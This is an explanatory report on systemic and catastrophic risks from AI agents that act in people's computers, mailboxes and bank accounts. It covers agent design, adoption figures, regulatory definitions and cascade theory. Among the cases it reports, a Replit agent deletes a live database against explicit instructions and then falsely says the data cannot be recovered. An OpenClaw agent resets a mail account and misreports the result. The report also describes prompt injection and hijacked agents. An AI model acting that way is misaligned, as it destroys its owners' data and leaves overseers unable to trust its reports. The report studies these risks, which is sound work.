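# Systemic and catastrophic risks of AI agents with access to personal computers and bank accounts

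## AI agents that act in people's computers and accounts

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses a series of actions and carries them out with software tools to reach a goal that a person has set. While a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent told to "book me a train to Leeds on Friday" opens the railway's website, compares fares, enters the passenger's name and, if its owner has given it a card number, buys the ticket. Programmers were the first to use agents in large numbers, in 2025. During 2026, people who had never written code began using them too, and some gave their agents access to a mailbox, a hard disk or a bank account.

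When a single agent fails, its owner loses some files or money, and hardly anyone else notices. Security researchers and financial regulators also worry that very many agents could fail together. Most agents run on a small number of AI models, and many install the same add-ons, read the same web pages and use the same banks, so one fault could reach many people through any of these. Whether that leads to a disaster depends a good deal on what the agents can access and how many are actually running.

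### How an agent works

The AI model inside an agent can do nothing by itself except produce text. The acting falls to ordinary software around it, which programmers call a harness. The two work in a loop:

1. The harness sends the model a long stretch of text. It contains the goal, a list of the tools on offer, a record of what has happened so far, and some description of the computer's present state, such as a list of files or the contents of a web page.
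2. The model answers with an action: the name of a tool and the details the tool needs. "Search the mailbox for messages from Harris Electrical" would be one.
3. The harness compares the action with any limits the owner has set and, if nothing stands in the way, runs the tool.
4. The tool returns a result, perhaps three emails or an error message. The harness adds this to the record and the loop starts again.

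An agent's run ends when the model answers with a closing message instead of an action, when the harness reaches a limit on time or cost, or when a person steps in. Agents differ mainly in their tools, and the same model may power both a coding agent and a browser agent. A coding agent's tools let it open and edit files and run tests. A browser agent's tools let it read a page's code or a screenshot, then click and type.

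The model learns about its task only through that one record, which contains both the owner's request and text from other people, such as a stranger's email. The model has to work out which to obey. In a prompt injection attack, it mistakes text it reads for an instruction it should follow. Each turn also builds on earlier ones. If the agent misreads an account number on turn three, it will probably use the wrong number on turn nine, and nothing in the loop itself makes it check the number again.

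The loop doesn't need a person to start it, either. OpenClaw is a free AI agent that people install on their own computers. *The Lobster in the Machine*, an essay from the United Nations University, describes how it runs permanently in the background and checks at intervals whether there is anything to do. The technical publisher O'Reilly gives the example of an OpenClaw agent that checks email at six every morning, drafts a reply while its owner is asleep, and can also send it.

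### One invoice, from inbox to payment

Suppose the owner of a small shop types to an agent, "Pay the electrician's invoice that came this week." The agent might take the following steps.

| What the agent does | Access it uses |
|---|---|
| Searches the inbox and opens the electrician's message | Read mail |
| Saves the attached invoice and extracts the sum and account number | Write files; often run code as well |
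| Compares the sum with the quote in the shop's documents | Read files |
| Signs in to the bank and checks that nobody has paid already | Use the bank password, or a browser that is still signed in; read the account |
| Fetches the one-time code that the bank sends | Read mail or text messages |
| Adds the electrician as a new payee | Change the bank account's settings |
| Submits the payment | Spend |
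| Enters the payment in the accounts and files the invoice | Write, move and rename files |
| Tells the electrician that the money is on its way | Send mail in the owner's name |

To carry out the owner's one-sentence instruction, the agent used nearly every kind of permission she could give. The passwords, keys and permissions that let an agent act in a person's or firm's name are its *delegated access*. This access usually covers much more than the task requires. To find one invoice, the agent needs one email, but mail services commonly open the whole mailbox, and the permission remains after the task is done. The bank sends a one-time code to make sure that the account's owner is present. Once an agent can read the messages in which such codes arrive, the code proves only that some person or program has access to those messages.

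Different kinds of access create different risks. Permission to read can expose secrets even though it changes nothing on the computer. A mailbox holds contracts, medical letters and password-reset links for other accounts, and a leaked secret cannot be made secret again. Permission to write and delete puts the owner's records at risk, and recovering them depends on her backups. Permission to run code is the broadest on most computers, because a command run under the owner's account can do almost anything the owner can. A rule against deleting files therefore achieves little if the agent can still run commands that delete them.

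Messages sent by an agent affect other people, who trust them because of the name they carry. Increasingly, the recipient may be another agent. Spending has the most direct cost, and whether it can be reversed depends on the means of payment. A bank can often reverse a card payment, while an instant transfer or a cryptocurrency payment is much harder to recover. Combinations of permissions matter more than any single one. An agent that can read private files and send messages can leak the files. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can spend money gives those strangers a way, however narrow, to get at the money.

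People grant agents this much access mostly because an agent that has to ask for everything saves little time. The invoice took nine steps, and a shop owner who had to approve each one would have been quicker paying it herself. People also like what wide access lets these programs do. UNU quotes an early OpenClaw user who was delighted that "it does everything a person could do with that Mac mini". But one of the project's maintainers warned that anyone who did not understand how to run a command line could not use OpenClaw safely.

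### Agents in the cloud and agents at home

It makes a difference whose computer the agent runs on. OpenAI itself ran the May 2025 cloud version of its coding agent Codex, giving each task a separate cloud environment with the customer's code already loaded. These environments had no internet access at first, but OpenAI later let customers turn it on. A mistake in such an environment damages a working copy of the code, and the customer can review the changes before accepting them. The provider can also monitor for problems across all its customers, fix a flaw for everyone on the same day, or shut the service down, but its own mistakes reach everyone just as quickly.

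OpenClaw, by contrast, runs on its owner's computer, where the harness can reach her files and the accounts she is signed in to. The OpenClaw Foundation, the non-profit that now looks after the project, describes the arrangement as "Your agent, your machine, your rules". Nobody can patch or stop all the copies from one place. The model usually runs elsewhere. On each turn, the harness typically sends its record to a commercial model, such as Anthropic's Claude, one of OpenAI's GPT models or China's DeepSeek, and waits for the next action. The agent may therefore still depend on an outside company for all its decisions. One exception is NemoClaw, a version from the chipmaker NVIDIA that installs OpenClaw together with open models that run on the user's own hardware.

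Many products fall between these two. A browser agent acts inside a browser on the user's machine, often with the user's accounts already open, while the model runs at the provider. Codex is now also available as a desktop program. OpenClaw has moved towards the cloud. Version 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, lets several colleagues share an agent session that keeps running after any of them closes their laptop. *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) describes its central component, the Gateway, which connects users and agents to tools, files and credentials. One installation may therefore hold the credentials of a whole team. The release brought stronger isolation, approval controls and audit records, but Franzen judges that users do not necessarily get that protection by default.

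Agents also differ in whose name they act under. Microsoft's Scout, which builds on OpenClaw's code, has its own identity, so a firm's records can show which actions came from the agent. A personal agent that works through its owner's accounts acts under the owner's name, which makes such agents hard to count from outside. Amplifying's *OpenClaw Foundation*, a page in an index of 44 agents, covers code on the public site GitHub that an agent provably produced. It lists no detectable signal for OpenClaw, but OpenClaw agents may still write code that can't be traced to them.

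### How many agents are there?

The usage figures in circulation measure different things. Downloads count file transfers, and one person may account for dozens of them. Registered accounts count sign-ups, while weekly active users are people who used the product in the past seven days. The most useful figure for assessing the danger of many agents failing together would be the number now running with live access to somebody's files or money, but nobody seems to publish it.

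The most reliable usage figures are for coding agents. More than a million developers used Codex in the month before its desktop app appeared in February 2026. By mid-March it had over 2 million weekly active users, and usage was five times its level at the start of the year. The total for all coding agents is surely higher now, since Codex is one of several and the figure is nearly nine months old. Comparable public figures are hard to find for browser agents such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, both released in 2025. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the research firm Gartner both considered AI browsers too risky for most organisations, which may have slowed their adoption at work. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would combine Atlas, Codex and the ChatGPT desktop app in a single program. As more products merge like this, separate counts of browser and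 coding agents will become less meaningful.

The usage figures for OpenClaw are the most striking but also the least certain. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025 as Warelay. It then had several other names, including Clawdbot, which Steinberger dropped after trademark complaints from Anthropic, and Moltbot, which lasted three days. It became OpenClaw on January 30, 2026. By then a post on the forum Hacker News had made it famous. According to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the project drew 2 million visitors and millions of installations within a few days, and Mac mini computers sold out because hobbyists wanted a separate machine to run an agent day and night. In February Steinberger joined OpenAI and announced that a foundation would take over the project. In March the Chinese government restricted the use of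 OpenClaw in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, while local governments in several Chinese technology centres set out to build an industry around it.

In July 2026 the OpenClaw Foundation wrote that 4.5 million "new claws" were "being born every week", but it did not define a claw. That rate would add 234 million a year, which is not plausible as a count of new users. The figure appears to count downloads, which also rise when an existing user updates the program or an automated test fetches a fresh copy.

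Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January, grew to more than 1.5 million agent accounts, as O'Reilly reports. The cloud security firm Wiz then found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 accounts each. ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026), a second-hand summary on a site that follows the project, reports that over 390,000 people had starred OpenClaw on GitHub and that over 135,000 copies were reachable from the open internet. Stars work as bookmarks, so they don't show how many people used the software. The exposed copies were at least installed and running, so they give a rough minimum for use at one time, but they leave out every copy that its owner had set up properly.

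Franzen notes that public interest, measured by Google searches, has cooled substantially since its peak in March 2026. The number of agents in use may not have fallen, however. According to ClawBeat, OpenAI, Microsoft and Tencent have meanwhile built the same kind of background agent into their own products, so people no longer need OpenClaw to have one. A cautious estimate is that at least a few million people use agents every week, most of them for programming, and that a smaller number, perhaps much smaller, have a personal agent with standing access to their mail and files.

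### What financial firms allow

A more careful count exists for finance. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results. The regulators surveyed 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and others, of which 105 completed the full survey, including detailed questions on agents. Of these 105, 80% used agents and another 14% planned to introduce them within a year.

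The survey sorts agents by how much they may do alone:

- 80% of the firms use agents for decision support. The agent gathers material and makes suggestions, and people decide. With an invoice, it would report that the bill matches the quote and is due on Friday.
- 46% have agents that carry out actions within rules the firm has set beforehand. Such an agent might pay any bill under £500 from a supplier already on the list, and nothing else.
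- 22% have agents with conditional autonomy, which need a person's approval for certain actions. The agent could deal with the invoice in its own way but would have to stop before, say, adding a new payee.
- 2% have agents with broad autonomy, which start and finish actions with limited human involvement at the time. The agent would notice the invoice, decide to pay it and pay it, and somebody might look at the accounts later.

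The shares overlap because one firm can have several kinds of agents. With 105 firms, 2% is about two firms. A firm's place on this scale is also a poor guide to how much harm its agents could do. An agent that manages meeting rooms with broad autonomy is less dangerous than one bound by rules that let it move large sums.

The firms' answers about the stakes are fairly reassuring. The most common agents help with office work and programming. Only 16% of the firms use agents for automated communication with customers, or 34% including those that plan to. No more than 9% use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, or plan to in the coming year. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) notes the same restraint. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater, which are some of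 the largest firms in the world, also do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that drew on a Financial Times report.

Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that the firms consider most important, up from 35% in 2024, and the three largest providers account for 79% of the reported cloud and computing relationships. Only 24% of the firms claimed a deep understanding of their suppliers' systems, as 凤凰网 reports, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. Although 94% had firm-wide policies or standards for AI, only around half reported ongoing monitoring, or periodic reviews of systems already in use. More than half (57%) considered the present risk of attackers exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale high or severe, and 80% rated it high or severe for the next one to three years.

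These answers are the firms' own reports, and the regulators warned that they describe the participants and are not a full assessment of the industry. Other surveys give very different figures. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, CIO Dive reports. That is about 58% of all the firms surveyed, compared with 2% reporting broad autonomy in Britain. Much of the gap is probably due to the word "autonomy", because an agent that pays small bills under fixed rules could count as autonomous in one survey and restricted in the other. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary of a global survey, reports that over half of financial firms are experimenting with agents and around 21% are past the pilot stage. The number of agents is also a poor guide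 to their power. The Bank of England has 2,000 agents and 5,800 employees, and expects to have 5,000 agents, its technology chief says in Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*. The British survey is more useful here because its questions cover what the agents are allowed to do.

However, it asks this only about the firms' own agents. The percentages don't cover customers who give a personal agent their banking password, and a bank's rules on payees and approvals for its own agents do not bind its customers' agents. Agents that shop and pay for consumers are still new. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* lists "agentic payments" among emerging uses, and public figures on how many people let an agent pay are scarce. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, on the long-term effects of AI on retail finance, still expects a large shift from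 financial business that people occasionally conduct themselves to services that run continuously on delegated authority. Even if banks tightly restrict their own agents for years, a growing share of the instructions they receive may come from agents they do not control.

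## What makes a failure systemic or catastrophic

Whether agents could do much more harm than losing their own users' files or money depends on how far a failure disrupts services that others rely on and whether anyone can repair the harm. People often conflate these two factors.

A *systemic failure* hits or spreads to so many linked parties that a service society relies on, such as payments, hospital care or electricity, stops working properly. Parties are linked if they share a supplier, deal with each other or need the same service. A *catastrophic failure* causes very large harm that nobody can undo or absorb within a reasonable time. Undoing harm means restoring what was there before, as when a firm recovers deleted files from a backup. Absorbing it means bearing the loss and carrying on, as when an insurer pays for a stolen car. How much time is reasonable depends on how long the people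 affected can wait. A hospital needs its drug records back within hours, while a museum can probably manage without its catalogue for a month.

Neither kind of failure implies the other. Suppose a fault in payment agents stops card payments across a country for an afternoon. This failure is systemic because everybody relies on the service, but it is not catastrophic, since shops are selling again by evening and most customers make their missed purchases the next day. Now suppose a single agent at a health insurer publishes the psychiatric records of ten million people. This is catastrophic because nobody can make those records secret again, but the failure is not systemic, as every clinic still opens as usual the next morning.

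### Three meanings of "systemic"

The word "systemic" comes from finance. After the 2008 crisis, the G20 governments asked for a common way to identify the institutions and markets whose failure would endanger everyone else. The IMF, BIS and FSB responded with *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which sets two conditions for a systemic event. Damage to all or part of the financial system must disrupt financial services, and the disruption must be able to seriously harm the real economy, meaning jobs, production and trade outside finance. A crash in share prices that makes millions of people poorer is not systemic, even if a deep recession follows, unless it also disrupts a financial service, for instance by weakening banks until they lend less. A service also counts as disrupted if it remains available but at a much higher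 price.

The IMF, BIS and FSB judge an institution's systemic importance by its size, whether others could take over its work, and how closely it is connected to other institutions. They add that firms too small to matter individually can matter as a group if they get into trouble at the same time. Personal AI agents would be an extreme case of such a group. The three bodies also warn against drawing a sharp line between what is systemic and what is not, because a weak economy can collapse under a shock that a healthy one would withstand.

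The EU's AI Act attaches systemic risk to a model, whereas financial authorities look for it in the connections between institutions. The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page sets three conditions. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, it must affect the EU market significantly, and it must be able to spread widely along the value chain, from a model's developer to the firms that build on it. A risk can meet this definition without any service stopping. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations).

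Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, conclude that under the EU AI Act a risk counts as systemic only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. A weak model is probably more likely than a strong one to delete the wrong folder, so on that reading careless deletion would not be a systemic risk even if millions of agents did it on the same day. Hacker and colleagues want the EU to drop the restriction.

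Recital 110 of the Act, one of its explanatory passages, lists a model's autonomy and access to tools among the factors that influence systemic risk. Guidance from the European Commission adds that these factors can decide whether a model is classed as posing systemic risk. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, also names several traits that matter for agents: a risk may materialise faster than countermeasures, set off chain reactions, be hard to reverse, or let a few people do disproportionate harm. But the Code singles out only four risks, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An ordinary accident with somebody's passwords is not among them, although a company could identify it under the Code's broader headings, which include major accidents and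 critical infrastructure. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act has turned systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category.

AI safety researchers use the term "systemic risk" most broadly. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of 86 academic papers, applies it to large-scale threats to entire societies or economies and identifies 13 categories, including environmental harm, structural discrimination and loss of control. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) note in an earlier draft of their paper that some AI companies' safety frameworks use "catastrophic risk" where others would say "systemic risk".

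People who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether a risk is systemic, because they define the term differently. Many AI safety researchers would count biased hiring software used across a whole economy. A central bank would not, since no financial service stops, and the software's status under the AI Act is doubtful because older models are biased too. The definitions also differ on permanence. Financial authorities don't require it, while Hacker and colleagues make possible irreversibility one of four criteria, along with scale, complexity and collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual losses. Permanence is worth assessing separately because it requires different safeguards. Isolating agents from one another can limit how far a failure spreads, but recovering from it takes backups and payments that a bank can still recall.

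### Five invented cases

| Case | Systemic? | Catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|
| A million users each lose $50 in unrelated errors over a year | No | No |
| One faulty update deletes files on five million computers in an hour | Yes, if enough of them run important services | Only if too few copies survive or repair takes too long |
| One company loses its whole database | Rarely | For the company, but seldom for society |
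| Agents empty a mid-sized bank in an afternoon | Only if other banks cannot fill the gap or the panic spreads | Probably not |
| A society slowly becomes unable to run its services without agents | Not yet | Not yet |

The million small losses add up to $50 million, but each victim can bear her own loss and no service is interrupted. It also matters that the losses are unrelated. If a single flaw had taken the same $50 from each victim in one day, the total would be the same, but the incident would show that one flaw can reach a million accounts. The next flaw might take $5,000 from each, for a total of $5 billion.

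The harm from the faulty update depends largely on whose computers it affects. If it hits five million home computers, people may lose many irreplaceable photographs, but society can still function. If the computers belong to pharmacies, hauliers and town halls, services stop. How long the damage lasts then depends on whether there are backups and how many people are available to restore them. At two hours per computer, the repair would take ten million hours, or about 5,000 people working for a year. Technicians who could easily help one firm would be too few if 10,000 firms needed them at the same time. An agent with permission to write to a connected backup drive can also delete the backup, which makes recovery harder.

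A company that loses its database may go bankrupt, and its staff and customers will suffer, but its competitors can usually take over. The exception is a company with no substitute. The IMF, BIS and FSB give the example of clearing and settlement, which ensures that money and securities change hands after a trade. If the only firm that does this in a country loses its records, that loss alone is enough to cause a systemic failure.

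AI agents could empty a bank in two ways. If customers' agents move deposits to other banks, the customers keep their money, but the bank may collapse because it has put most of those deposits into long-term loans. If hijacked agents steal the money, some of it may never be recovered. *Systemic cyber risk* (2020), a report by the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system, sets the threshold for a systemic event at the point where the financial system can no longer absorb the shock. Deposit insurance and central bank loans usually keep the failure of one mid-sized bank below that threshold, but they might not if twenty banks failed in the same afternoon.

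The hardest case to classify is a society that forgets how to manage without agents. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) counts slow, large-scale erosion as a systemic risk alongside sudden catastrophe. The financial definition would not count the loss of skills until it disrupted a service. It seems better to treat dependence as a condition that makes other failures worse. If nobody remembers how to process payments by hand, an outage that would have lasted an afternoon may last for weeks. One could fairly object that the lost skills are themselves a huge and irreversible harm, but societies have given up many skills without suffering much, because the replacements kept working.

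### Three routes from a local fault to a wide one

A local fault can become a wide failure because many agents share its cause, because it spreads from agent to agent, or because markets or the public react to it. The simplest way to tell a shared cause from the other two is to ask whether the second victim would still have been harmed if the first had not been.

Agents that never interact can still fail together if their failures share a cause. For example, if an update makes a popular model misread European dates, a shop's agent and a dentist's agent will both pay their bills late. Such a *correlated failure* is more likely in a *model monoculture*, where many agents rely on the same few models or providers.

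A failure is a *cascade* when the fault spreads from one victim to others who would otherwise have been safe. For example, a shop's agent accepts a forged account number and passes it to the accountant's agent, which enters it in the records of 30 other clients. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work for the US Federal Reserve system but write in their own names, explain in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that whether a cascade dies out depends on how many further agents each compromised agent compromises on average. If the average is below one, the cascade stays small. At 0.8, one compromised agent leads on average to five in all, because 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on adds up to 5. If the average is above one, the cascade can take over a large part of the population. At 1.5, the tenth round alone adds about 58 agents, and the rounds keep growing until the cascade runs short of new targets.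 This is theory, and nobody has yet measured the real average for agents in everyday use.

Markets or the public can react to a failure in ways that hurt parties whose own systems work perfectly. According to the ESRB, the mere belief that account balances at one or several institutions are permanently lost could cause bank runs and panic. Agents may react too. Nagaraj and Lee show that if agents copy one another more closely under stress, they can fail together even if each runs on a different model.

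The three routes call for different defences. Cutting the connections between agents can stop a cascade, but it does nothing about a faulty update that has already reached all of them. Using several models limits how many agents such an update reaches. Neither measure will calm frightened depositors. This may be why Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, writing on AI in finance, list common exposures and interconnectedness as separate sources of systemic risk. A single event can also spread by all three routes in turn.

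A shared cause alone does not make a failure systemic. Nagaraj and Lee call a risk "systematic" if many parties share it, so it doesn't average out as their number grows, and "systemic" if it threatens the system as a whole. A flaw that made every agent misspell the same word would be systematic but harmless.

### The argument in five premises

The argument that agents could cause a catastrophe runs as follows:

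1. Many people and firms give agents real authority over their files, accounts and money.
2. Agents sometimes do harm, by mistake or because an attacker has hijacked them.
3. Such failures can strike many agents at once or spread among them.
4. They can outrun the people who would stop them.
5. The harm can exceed what anyone can reverse or absorb.

The conclusion follows only if a single failure can be fast, spread and be permanent. If different failures have these properties, the ones that spread might all be easy to repair.

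If people kept the authority to act, an agent's bad suggestion would do no harm until a person acted on it. The best objection is that those with the most to lose are already holding back, since only 2% of the British financial firms that answered the regulators' detailed questions have agents with broad autonomy.

The serious objection to worrying about how many agents there are and what they can reach is that people also make mistakes and fall for fraud, so agents that do so less often would make the world safer on balance, even if they sometimes do harm.

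If failures did not strike together or spread, society would mostly face losses like the million separate $50 errors, which insurers can predict and price. One agent with extraordinary access, like the one that published the psychiatric records, could still cause a catastrophe. Sceptics can reply that owners give their agents different tools, permissions and tasks, so a fault shared by every agent might do serious damage in only a few cases.

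If people could always step in quickly enough, even a fault that spreads would cause only a short outage. One objection to the premise about speed is that protection need not depend on human reactions, because payment limits and automatic shut-offs work as fast as the agents do.

Finally, the argument assumes that society cannot always reverse or absorb the harm. If it could, agents might often cause systemic failures without ever causing a catastrophe. The objection to this premise is that rich societies have large reserves for emergencies, including backups, insurance, deposit guarantees and central bank lending.

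Nagaraj and Lee partly answer that objection. A bank's capital can absorb its losses because both are sums of money, and later income can replace what the bank lost. Nothing similar can offset the leak of a medical file. They also prove that only prevention works against irreversible harm, but the proof assumes that no review can intercept the harmful action. If a review stops nine in ten such actions, whether the remaining tenth is tolerable depends on the action. Because the result depends on how people build these systems, a different design could weaken it.

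The five premises show that a catastrophe is possible, but not that it is likely. To estimate the likelihood, we can multiply the probabilities of the premises, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. If the first two are certain and each of the other three has a one in ten chance in a given year, the probability of a catastrophe that year is 1 in 1,000. If those three chances are three in ten instead, it is 27 in 1,000. People who differ only moderately on each premise can therefore disagree greatly about the overall risk.

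The premises also affect one another. Nagaraj and Lee adapt a formula from bank lending. They calculate the expected harm from one agent by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and the agent's reach. If one payment in 100,000 goes wrong, each error costs $400 per account, and the agent can reach 50 accounts, the expected harm is 20 cents per payment. Multiplying averages is accurate only if the three quantities vary independently, but an attacker would choose the agents with the greatest reach, so the probability of harm would rise with reach. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, ignoring such dependence understated the expected harm by a factor of 2.1.

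## Mistakes by agents, and how they pass to other agents

Agents can do harm without an attacker. They have deleted a company's database and a researcher's email while working with ordinary permissions for well-meaning owners. Each loss was limited to one owner. Such mistakes can cause a systemic failure only if very many agents make them at once, or if one agent's mistake misleads the next.

### Three deletions

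In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent, which writes programs from users' descriptions. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent could do this because it worked directly on the live data, with no separate copy for development. According to Lemkin, who described the episode on X as it unfolded, the agent then told him the data could not be recovered. He tried the restore function anyway, and it worked. Replit afterwards began separating development and live databases.

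In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she agreed. The inbox was so large that the harness had to compress the agent's record of the task, which removed her instruction to wait. The agent had permission to delete mail as well as read it, and it began deleting. Yue wrote on X that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Mail services usually keep deleted messages for some weeks, so an owner who acts quickly can often recover them.

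The third deletion happened in a laboratory study. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenClaw agents their own mailboxes and let researchers put them under pressure. One researcher told an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, a made-up password and later asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails. When she kept pressing, it proposed resetting the whole mail account, asked twice whether she was sure, and did it using its unrestricted access to the computer's command line. The reset broke Ash's mail connection, and its owner had to set it up again by hand. Ash reported that the password was gone, but the email was still on the mail provider's server.

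Lemkin and Yue had both forbidden what their agents did, but the software around the agents did not enforce those instructions and carried out the deletions. In the Replit and Ash cases, the agent also misreported the result. If Lemkin had trusted the agent's report, he might have given up on data he could still recover. Shapira and colleagues see such false reports as a particular danger of agents, because people and other programs make decisions based on them.

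The known cases show that agents can delete things against explicit instructions, but nobody can say how common such losses are. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, cites the Replit and Meta cases as examples of the dramatic failures that become public. Firms have little reason to publish the smaller failures they discover internally.

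### Errors over a long task

If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the probability that it gets all *n* steps right is *pⁿ*. The shop owner's agent took nine steps to pay the invoice. The table shows the probability of getting every step right for that task and for two longer ones.

| Reliability per step | 9 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
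|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 37% | Almost zero |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time makes at least one error in most tasks of 100 steps. Errors in short tasks also add up when many people use agents. If a million agents each paid one invoice a week, and each payment took nine steps at 99.9% reliability per step, about 9,000 payments would involve an error every week. Most of these errors would probably be minor, such as a misfiled receipt, and they would be unrelated to one another.

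The table assumes that a single wrong step ruins the task, but agents can often repair their errors. A coding agent that writes a faulty line, for example, can run the tests, see one fail and correct the line. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of those errors, its chance of finishing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%, the same as for an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of its steps and repairs none.

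An agent can repair an error only if it can see it and undo it. Reid and colleagues point out that software is an unusually favourable field for agents, because tests reveal errors quickly and developers can also use those tests to train the models. They reproduce a chart from the evaluation group METR, based mostly on software tasks, which shows that the length of tasks agents complete 80% of the time has grown rapidly since late 2024. In law, by contrast, only a qualified person can judge the result. In long-range planning, there may be no correct answer to compare with, and an early error affects every later step. An agent may also notice an error at once but be unable to undo it, for example if it has emptied the wrong database and there is no backup.

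Errors may also go unnoticed in documents. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, published by Microsoft researchers in April 2026, tested 19 models on simulated long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, including programming, crystallography and music notation. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, which were among the best models at the time, corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content. The damage at each edit may have been small. In a job of 20 edits, losing 1.4% of the remaining correct content each time would corrupt about a quarter of the document.

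Newer models have since replaced those three and may well do better. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* also describes the work as a controlled evaluation of how well information is preserved. People who read their drafts would probably catch some of the damage sooner, but people delegate long jobs so that they don't have to read every draft.

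### How one agent's error becomes another's

An error passes between agents when one accepts another's wrong output as valid input. Reid and colleagues call this a cascading reliability failure and use a travel booking to illustrate the misunderstanding behind it. A contractor asks a company's chatbot to book a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on accurately but leaves out where he is leaving from and which class he should fly. The booking agent assumes he is an executive leaving from head office, as travellers usually are, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

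Neither agent obviously malfunctioned. The chatbot passed on the information it was given, and the booking agent made an assumption that would have been right on most days. If the form had contained an empty field for the departure airport, the booking agent could have stopped and asked. Once it had paid, the expense system, the hotel agent and the contractor's calendar would all have treated the wrong flight as correct. The consequences of an error can therefore spread without any further mistake.

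Reid and colleagues name three conditions that make such cascades more likely:

- Agents pass work to each other in ordinary prose. A vague or wrong sentence can look perfectly acceptable, whereas a form with fixed fields shows what is missing.
- Nobody compares the final result with what the user originally wanted. Each agent checks only its own part, so every part can pass while the whole is wrong.
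- The agents share a model and therefore tend to overlook the same errors.

Early errors seem to do the most harm. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's measurements of a chain of agents in which one planned the work, one carried it out and one criticised the result. A flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

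Agents can also pass on an error without sending a message. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by the group AI Digest, agents built on models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one, running OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was asked to look it up and created an empty file with the list's name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Each agent had spent more than eight hours on the search when a person ended it.

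The only loss was time. But an invented supplier or allergy record could enter a firm's files in the same way, and agents that later read those files would have no indication that it was false.

Errors become harder to trace and undo when they cross from one organisation to another, and they can lead to disputes among many firms. Two firms' agents may use the same form but mean different things by "deadline" or "authorised". Each firm normally sees only its own logs, so neither can follow the error from beginning to end. Once an agent has made a binding commitment to another firm, its owner can't cancel the commitment without that firm's cooperation or a court's help, and both are much slower than the agents.

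In consultations with Australian companies in 2026, Reid and colleagues found that firms rarely built systems in which agents coordinate with one another. Agents that dealt with customers had narrow tasks. Often only one was active at a time, and it received the whole original request instead of a summary. This design leaves little room for mistakes to cascade from one agent to another. The main exception was programming, where one agent commonly divides the work among several others.

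A firm may also be part of a larger system without knowing it. If a customer sends a personal agent to a firm's chatbot, two agents with different owners are dealing with each other, even though the firm designed the chatbot for people. Reid and colleagues consider consumers' agents where they affect organisations but don't analyse dealings between two consumers' agents.

### Experiments on groups of agents

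For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues ran six agents on two chat servers for two weeks. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer, a memory it could edit, and few or no restrictions on its tools. Twenty AI researchers gave the agents ordinary tasks and also tried to make them fail. The paper describes eleven failures in detail and five cases in which the agents mostly resisted the researchers' attempts.

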